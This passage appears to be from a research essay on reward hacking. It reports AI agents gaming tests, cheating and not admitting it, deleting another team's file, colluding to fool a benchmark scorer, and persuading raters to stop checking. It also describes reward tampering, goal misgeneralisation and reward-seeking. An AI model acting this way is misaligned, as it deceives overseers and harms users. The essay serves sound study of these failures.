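Few studies directly compare ensembles with causal methods, partly because ensembles take more compute to train. Lu and colleagues, for example, left out WARM, a related method that averages the weights of several reward models, because it would have exceeded their budget of one model. The two approaches could work together, since a causal method can target a bias that all the models in an ensemble share, and the ensemble can reduce the errors that differ between them.

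## Which kinds of reward hacking does the comparison not explain?

A driving policy trained by imitation gets into unfamiliar situations by accident, whereas reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that scores well because of an error in the learned reward. Causal methods may stop a reward model from rewarding length or flattery, but training then pushes the policy towards behaviour that exploits whatever errors remain.

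Suppose that a reward model gives its top score to one bad answer in 10,000 and scores all the others correctly. A policy that answers without regard to the score produces such an answer once in 10,000 attempts. Best-of-n sampling produces one whenever the n candidates include one, which has a probability of

1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

That is about 10% for n = 1,000, 63% for n = 10,000 and 99% for n = 50,000. A held-out test of 2,000 answers would miss the flaw 82% of the time.

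Invariance theory partly answers this objection, because its worst case includes extreme values of the spurious features. For example, if a reward model ignores length, padding a response cannot raise its score.

Invariant prediction considers the worst case only over a defined set of data environments, and a policy can act outside that set. It can push a causal feature to values that never appeared in the training data. For the usual losses, Arjovsky and colleagues call a predictor invariant if the expected target agrees between environments at the feature values they share, so comparing environments provides no evidence about other values. A policy can also change how the score is produced, which the theory assumes does not happen.

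### The right feature outside its usual range

The Feeding robot that moved the spoon past the person's mouth had a learned reward that extrapolated a causal feature wrongly. The same could happen with text. Suppose that worked examples improve an explanation up to a point, so that the true reward for x examples is

x − x²/20.

This is highest at x = 10 and negative beyond x = 20. If the training data contain equal numbers of explanations with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 examples, the best straight line is

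0.1 + 0.8x.

The learned reward's error on the training data never exceeds 0.1 points. For an explanation with 30 examples, however, it is 24.1, while the true reward is −15.

This case has no spurious feature to remove, because the only input is the number of examples, which influences the true reward. Comparing data environments could even make this real cause look unstable. If one environment contained explanations with 0 to 2 examples and another contained those with 2 to 4, the best-fitting lines would have slopes of 0.9 and 0.7, so a method looking for a stable linear rule would find none. A more flexible method could fit the curve between 0 and 4 examples, but the data would not determine whether the curve continues to 30.

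The best defence of the comparison is that imitation learning has the same problem. A cloned policy can use the right inputs and still extrapolate badly outside the situations the expert encountered, which Spencer and colleagues explain by covariate shift, without any spurious feature. The example therefore counts against borrowing causal remedies more than against the comparison itself. However, a policy that merely drifted would rarely write 30 examples, whereas optimisation pushes towards that number because the score keeps rising.

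### Tests and other programmed scores

Some reward hacking involves no learned reward. Developers often check coding agents with automated tests, which run the agent's program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Nobody fitted these tests to data, so they can't have picked up a spurious correlation. An agent can still pass them without solving the task, for instance by writing a program that works only on the tested inputs.

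Rates of such behaviour differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. Some of this cheating does not involve tests. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The request did not say to keep files that were in use, a condition most people would take for granted.

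A model with a low rate of cheating can still cheat. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

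Instructions and teammates' behaviour also affect whether agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

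These figures come from evaluations, so they show agents exploiting a check but not how they learned to do so. Evidence about training is more indirect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the system card (safety report) that accompanied Anthropic's Fable 5. The card describes a model that increasingly tracks whether it can exploit its task for reward, and this tracking can affect its behaviour.

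Someone defending the comparison could point out that passing the tests is an effect of a correct program, much as a gauge reading is an effect of pressure. Suppose that 70% of honest attempts are correct, that correct programs always pass, and that wrong ones pass 5% of the time. Then

P(correct given pass) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05) = 0.98.

If a third of agents instead write programs that pass the tests without solving the task, the figure drops to 0.58. The tests become less informative because agents now influence the result directly.

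The comparison explains why the check fails, but the remedies for causal confusion don't apply because there is no reward model to retrain and no misleading input to mask. The tests worked as written, so someone has to write better tests or state the missing condition.

### Changing how the score is produced

An agent can also interfere with the scoring itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a simulated grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

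a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended weights are a = 1 for diamonds and b = −1 for rocks. The program starts with weights that reward rocks instead, but visiting a square with a user on it corrects them. Stepping on certain other squares switches the weights between 1 and −1. A standard reinforcement learning agent that plans perfectly sets both weights to 1 and then brings in every rock and diamond it can find.

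With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the score is −1 under the intended weights and 3 under the altered ones. The contents are the same, but the equation that scores them has changed. Invariance theory excludes such interventions because prediction would be impossible if the target's own equation could change without restriction.

Including the weights among the causes would restore the invariance, because the score would then follow one stable equation and switching a weight would be an ordinary intervention on an input. But this causal model would correctly predict the score, including the 3 points after tampering, even though what the designers want hasn't changed. The model would help an agent tamper more effectively.

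Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark the agent's decisions and its rewards. In the grid, actions influence the reward by two routes:

action → rocks and diamonds → reward
action → weights → reward.

The designers want the agent to use only the upper route. An agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if that variable lies on a path from one of its actions to its reward. If the diagram has no lower route, the agent therefore cannot gain reward by tampering with the weights, but the presence of that route shows only that tampering might increase the reward.

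One of their remedies cuts the lower route by changing what the agent maximises. Instead of adding up

score(state at time t, weights at time t)

over future steps, the agent evaluates its plans with

score(state at time t, weights now).

Changing the weights later no longer raises the planned score directly, but it would still change the agent's later actions. If the agent takes this into account, it avoids the user and gathers rocks, which keeps the original mistake from being corrected. If it plans as though its present weights would guide all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, and it eventually gathers diamonds as intended.

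These conclusions require assumptions, for example that the weights affect the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues also stress that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward. The causal notation is useful here, but the remedy changes the agent's objective, whereas the methods from imitation learning change which inputs a predictor uses.

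An agent can also tamper with the scoring program's input. In another version of the grid, the agent can cover parts of its camera view with pictures of diamonds. The program and its weights are unchanged, but its input no longer shows what is in the goal area.

When people provide the reward, their standards of judgement take the place of the weights. Suppose a rater approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Over a long exchange, a policy convinces the rater that its reasoning needs no checking. The rater now approves 80% of wrong answers, so the rule linking correctness to approval has changed. By contrast, an answer that flatters a rater who always liked flattery exploits a stable bias in the labels.

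The boundary between the two cases depends on what counts as an input. If the reward model's input is the whole exchange, one stable rule might describe the rater's approval throughout, including the effect of persuasion. The reward model could then be invariant and predict approval accurately but be wrong about the true reward.

Most of Everitt and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, and they considered the agents of the time mostly incapable of serious tampering. That assessment is out of date, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that worked together on ways to fool or tamper with a benchmark's automated scorer.

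### The right reward and the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the policy learns to pursue something that accompanied it during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still navigated competently to the end and generally ignored the coin.

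The agent may still pick up the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same problem, reports that an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed randomly, possibly because it lay in the agent's path. To account for such accidents, Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often a policy would touch a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the coin less often than such a policy would, so its success rate alone would have been a poor guide to what it had learned.

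An agent that learns to head for the end of the level instead of the coin is closer to causal confusion than most reward hacking is. The end of the level is like the brake light because it predicted the reward perfectly in training without influencing it. The score has no error for the policy to exploit. Training examples that separate the coin from the end of the level also help, as examples of a cup without a bowl would help the robot that always saw the two together. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

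Other tasks need more varied training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

In CoinRun, unlike in imitation learning, the change comes from someone else moving the coin. The agent had practised throughout its training, but the coin was always at the end of the level, so it could not have learned from any amount of practice on those levels whether the coin or the end earned the reward.

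*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition under which such a mistake can persist through training. Suppose pursuing the wrong goal can reduce true reward in only a share α of training levels, and the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. If training gets only within ε of the best possible reward and α is no larger than ε, it may produce this policy.

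For example, with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the policy's average loss in training is at most 0.01, which is too small to rule it out. If 90% of levels after training separate the goals and the policy loses at least 0.5 in each of these, its average loss after training is at least 0.45. The same imbalance keeps training loss too low to rule out a cloned driver that repeats its last action.

Their remedy is adversarial search during training. A second program looks for levels with high regret, the gap between the policy's reward and the best achievable reward in that level. If the policy ignores the cheese, the program can move the cheese away from the corner until ignoring it loses substantial reward. In theory, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels. In experiments, existing methods were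 more robust than ordinary training but did not always find such a policy. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is reliable in unusual levels, which may be where a learned reward model has the least evidence.

The same kind of confusion can affect the reward model instead of the policy. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces a task in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success. A reward model may therefore learn to reward calm water, and a policy can then get that reward by standing still anywhere.

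For a language model, the misleading correlate could be the grader's approval, because approval accompanies every success in training. Højmark and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used the style measured how much the grader's supposed preference influenced behaviour.

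This intervenes on the model's beliefs, so it can detect an influence that never appears in the model's reasoning. The grader's influence tended to grow across checkpoints of an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning without safety training, while the influence of other authorities stayed comparatively small. The difference was 33 points in an open model and 86 in a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards.

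Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking, the tendency to pursue a grader's approval, from reward hacking. A model may exploit tests out of narrow habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as good behaviour earns approval. But if the grader is flawed, seeking its approval can lead to hacking, and even with a perfect grader, the model might misbehave when it isn't being graded. Goal misgeneralisation may therefore contribute to some hacking of programmed tests, although the tests contain no learned correlation.

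### Sorting the cases

The table separates the main fault in each case from any contributing faults. A specification counts as flawed if the score or label differs from what the designers intended even when nobody interferes with it. The scoring process counts as changed if the agent alters the score's weights, its inputs or the judge's standards.

| Case | Spurious feature | Coverage gap | Flawed specification | Changed scoring process |
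|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver that brakes when the brake light is on | Main | Contributes | – | – |
| CoinRun agent that ignores the moved coin | Main | Contributes | – | – |
| Reward model that favours calm water | Main | Contributes | – | – |
| Robot that moves the spoon past the mouth | – | Main | – | – |
| Explanation with 30 worked examples | – | Main | – | – |
| Lists that raters like regardless of quality | Contributes | – | Main | – |
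| Program that passes the tests without solving the task | – | – | Main | – |
| Agent that deletes another team's file to free up space | – | – | Main | – |
| Agent that switches the weight on rocks | – | – | – | Main |
| Agent that covers its camera with pictures of diamonds | – | – | – | Main |
| Policy that persuades a rater to stop checking | – | – | – | Main |

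## Can fresh labels on the policy's own outputs cure reward hacking?

Some learned rewards fail because nobody labelled a behaviour that the policy later discovered, such as moving a spoon behind a patient's head. In imitation learning, the reliable fix for such gaps is DAgger, in which the expert labels the correct action in the situations the learner reaches. The counterpart for reward models is to have people label the policy's own outputs.

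In each round, developers optimise the policy against the current reward model for a limited time and then sample pairs of its outputs. Raters choose the better output in each pair, and the developers retrain the reward model with these labels before optimising again. If the policy has started to pad its answers, raters see the padding and can mark it down, so the next reward model should stop rewarding it.

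In 2017, Christiano and colleagues were already collecting comparisons during training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) credits Bai and colleagues with being the first to repeat the whole RLHF cycle, in 2022. Bai and colleagues wanted to correct their reward model's unreliability on high-scoring answers, which they blamed on a lack of data about such answers.

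### What carries over from the DAgger guarantee

DAgger guarantees that, after enough rounds, the learner makes few errors in the situations it reaches and so performs well over the whole task. The argument that errors become rare holds whatever causes the new situations, even an optimiser that searches for flaws. It should therefore apply to reward models under similar assumptions, including that some available reward model fits all the collected labels. After enough rounds, one of the reward models would be accurate on the outputs of the policy trained against it.

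Such accuracy limits reward hacking. Let e be the learned reward's average error on the policy's outputs and e₀ its average error on the reference policy's outputs. Then

gain in true reward ≥ gain in learned reward − e − e₀.

If the learned reward rises by 2 points and the errors average 0.3 and 0.2, the true reward has risen by at least 1.5 points.

However, the inequality doesn't show how much better the policy could have been. A DAgger expert gives the right action, even if the learner would never have tried it. A rater only chooses between two of the policy's outputs, and if both are poor, the choice doesn't show what a good one would look like. If both flatter the user, the choice also provides no information about flattery, so raters need to compare some new outputs with older ones.

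Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a closer counterpart to DAgger's advantage over learning from fixed data. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the answers of the ideal policy, R how far apart the two policies' parameters may be, and ε the acceptable error. Leaving out constants and minor factors, a learner that sees only the starting policy's answers needs at least

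C/ε²

comparisons in the worst case. A learner that draws each batch from its newest policy needs the larger of

R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε).

For C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this reduces the number of comparisons from a million to about 39,000. Fewer are needed because each improved policy produces answers closer to the ideal ones, which makes the next labels more informative. The first batch must still contain about C comparisons because its answers come from the starting policy.

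The proof assumes that the learner can represent the ideal policy exactly and that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true reward. A modified version avoids the dependence on C by drawing half of each batch from a fixed set of answers designed to reduce uncertainty. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also proposes deliberate exploration and proves that the total shortfall in reward grows only polynomially with the model's parameters. Neither result protects against errors the raters share.

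### Repeated rounds in practice

Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds with small models, and each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the rater. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the rater's choices had 70 or 160 million.

In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, with every method of combining the old and new comparisons. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, partly because the fourth reward model then had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 also kept the true reward from falling below zero, so fresh comparisons helped even without a larger training set. The gains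 shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from the previous round's policy did not recover from its early over-optimisation, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compares fresh and fixed data more directly. The researchers trained a language model with 9 billion parameters, using a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro as the rater. One procedure collected every comparison from the starting policy. Another updated the policy and a separate reward model after each batch of 64 comparisons, and used that reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the second procedure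 matched what the first achieved with 200,000, measured by how often the rater preferred the trained model to the original. Asghari and colleagues project by extrapolation that a million comparisons under the second procedure would match a billion under the first.

Frequent updates caused earlier online methods to collapse after improving for a number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every answer, which makes the policy slightly more likely to give that answer again.

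Tien and colleagues had less success with their simulated robots. They started from a reward and a policy trained on the original recordings. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten recordings from the newest policy, compared these with one another and with all the original recordings, and trained the reward and the policy a little further. The error on test comparisons was very low, but the policy's true reward and success rate remained poor. They call this a preliminary exploration, and they did not select the ten recordings for how informative they were.

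Tien and colleagues' fresh labels may have failed because the team kept training a policy that had already learned to exploit the reward, since Wolf and colleagues got their best results when they went back to the original policy. The new recordings may also have carried too little weight relative to the old ones. Tien and colleagues tested neither explanation, so their result shows that fresh labels can fail but doesn't establish why.

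### Which outputs to label

People can label far fewer outputs than a reward model can score. Suppose again that one answer in 10,000 is bad but gets the reward model's top score. A random sample of 100 answers would include one of these only 1% of the time. If developers instead use the reward model to score 50,000 answers, about five will be bad answers with the top score. Labelling the 100 highest-scoring answers will probably catch them, unless many good answers score just as high.

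If developers already suspect that the reward wrongly favours some feature, they can search the high-scoring outputs for extreme cases of it. In the Reacher task, the learned reward favoured fast joint movement. A few comparisons between an arm spinning at full speed and an arm touching the target would have contradicted that reward directly.

Developers can also vary one feature at a time, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend. By their formula, if quality and length have a correlation of 0.9 in a policy's answers, the better answer is shorter in about 14 of 100 random pairs. If an answer that is both better and longer wins 80% of the time, this could mean that raters care only about quality or that they give quality and length equal weight. If they weight the two equally, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the better answer wins 50% of the time when it is shorter, and that the longer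 of two equally good answers wins 67% of the time.

| Use of 100 labels | Labels that bear on the question | Expected result if only quality counts | Expected result if length counts equally | Risk of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 14 | Better answer wins 11 | Better answer wins 7 | 11% |
| The same answer with and without padding | 100 | Longer version wins 50 | Longer version wins 67 | 4% |
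| Pairs in which the better answer is shorter | 100 | Better answer wins 80 | Better answer wins 50 | Under 0.1% |

The risks are for a cutoff about halfway between the two expected results. Pairs in which quality and length conflict are the most informative, but finding them requires already knowing which answer is better. Padding an answer doesn't require this knowledge, but it must leave everything else about the answer unchanged. Random pairs do tolerably well here only because the policy still writes some short answers. Once optimisation has made every answer equally long, random pairs of its outputs provide no evidence about length.

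Developers who don't suspect a particular shortcut can train several reward models on the same data and label the pairs of outputs on which the models disagree. This works if the models have learned different explanations of the labels. If they have all learned the same shortcut, they will agree on the pairs that would expose it, and developers won't label those pairs.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends labeling pairs of outputs that are nearly tied, because their labels are the hardest to predict. It reports more accurate reward models and better best-of-n results than existing methods. But if developers use the learned reward to find near-ties, they may miss reward hacking, since a hacked output typically scores far above an honest one.

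### Ranking recordings to save questions

Chen and colleagues, who devised the task with the rippling water, proposed IMPEC, which combines disagreement between reward models with ranking. Their reward network has a probability distribution over its weights, so drawing several sets of weights gives several plausible reward models. IMPEC also keeps a ranked list of recordings. It repeatedly selects the recording whose place in the list should reveal the most about the weights, and a person compares it with others until its place is clear.

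Placing a new recording in the ranking produces many labels, because it must be worse than every recording above it and better than every recording below it. With 30 distinct ranks, about five comparisons can place a recording and yield up to 30 labels. The current reward model can reduce the number of comparisons further by predicting roughly where the recording belongs. The method then trains the reward model on the new labels and selects the next recording.

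Chen and colleagues tested IMPEC on six grid tasks with misleading correlations, and gave every method the same number of questions. In a task where the agent has to get past a row of lava, policies earned an average true reward of 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with random pairs. IMPEC had the higher average on all six tasks, but the difference was small on two. In a larger test, 2 of 25 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 of 25 with random pairs, which is suggestive but could be chance (p = 0.082). Six runs also failed with a method that chose pairs for their expected information but didn't build a ranking.

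In another comparison, it took 1,500 random pairs to give results as consistent as IMPEC's. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, counting only the 150 pairs it received at the start. IMPEC also used 150 ranking questions, so it needed one-fifth as many human answers.

The method has two weaknesses as a cure for reward hacking. It draws its recordings from a fixed dataset, so its queries can't cover behaviour that first appears in a later policy. One wrong answer can also misplace a recording and produce many wrong labels. Chen and colleagues kept such noise low in their tests.

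For language models, the benefit of carefully selecting which outputs to label is uncertain. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no advantage over random pairs in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. It tested one strategy, which chose prompts by the model's uncertainty and then pairs by the gap between their rewards. It attributes the result to the current policy already supplying a rich set of answers and to pretrained models needing little guidance. Both the selective and the random method labelled fresh outputs, so the result is evidence against this kind of selection, not against fresh labels. It also doesn't show whether deliberately varying a suspected feature would help.

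### Staying near the labelled data

Developers can avoid some of this labelling by keeping the policy close to outputs that people have already judged. If the policy produces no output more than C times as often as the reference policy does, the learned reward's average error on the policy's outputs is at most C times its average error on the reference policy's outputs. Spencer and colleagues' limit for cloned policies follows the same reasoning.

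The KL penalty provides such a limit. For a prompt whose learned rewards span at most B points, the factor exp(r/β) in the optimised policy gives

C ≤ exp(B/β).

Suppose B is 2 and the average error on the reference policy's answers is 0.01 points. With β = 1, C is at most 7.4, so the error after optimisation is at most about 0.07 points. With β = 0.1, the limit on C is about 485 million, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. Kim and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β, and Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001. At these strengths, the penalty discourages unusual answers but doesn't ensure that the learned reward is accurate on the answers the policy still gives.

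Repeated rounds can weaken the penalty further if each one ties the policy to the previous round's policy instead of the original. Kim and colleagues point out that, for an unchanged reward, the policy after K rounds gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the original policy) × exp(K × r/β).

In the earlier example of a slight preference for long answers, the odds of a long answer were about 10 to 1 after one round of optimisation and would be about 9,500 to 1 after four. This may be another reason why going back to the original policy worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

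Tien and colleagues tried a divergence penalty with their robots, and it made the results worse. They trained a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish behaviour in the reward model's training data from behaviour during reinforcement learning. They used its output to estimate the KL divergence between the two, multiplied the estimate by a weight between 0.01 and 10, and subtracted the result from the learned reward. No weight improved the policy. They explain that the discriminator, which they did not update while the policy trained, gave the policy a second learned score to exploit.

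This result doesn't apply directly to the KL penalty for language models. Developers can compute that penalty from the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to each token, so there is no discriminator for the policy to fool. The robot experiment does suggest that replacing an exact penalty with a learned estimate is risky, at least if nobody retrains the estimate as the policy changes.

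### What fresh labels leave unrepaired

Fresh labels can't correct the raters' own mistakes. Kim and colleagues note that if the labels differ from the true preferences, the policy converges to the raters' preferences instead. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 60% of the time, optimisation with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 58, and further rounds with the same raters would not correct this. This problem could not show up in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues or Asghari and colleagues, because in each the same simulated rater supplied the labels and judged the results.

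Labels also arrive more slowly than the policy changes. Wolf and colleagues' policies trained for 6,000 steps between sets of labels. Asghari and colleagues tested a procedure that collected 25,600 comparisons before each retraining. They note that shorter intervals give better results but that training new models so often becomes too expensive, so their main method adjusts the existing models in small steps. With human raters, training would also have to pause until people finished labelling.

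Finally, each round of labelling corrects only the errors that appear in its sample. A thousand comparisons cover only 2,000 answers, so they would usually miss a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000. Further optimisation then makes the flawed answers common, and the next round of labels is likely to catch them. In a laboratory this delay wastes some training, but a policy already acting on real systems may do damage before anyone labels the flawed answers. The retrained reward model may also have a different rare flaw, which further optimisation can make common in turn. The over-optimisation that remained after Wolf and colleagues' fourth round fits this pattern, although the small size of their reward models could also explain it.
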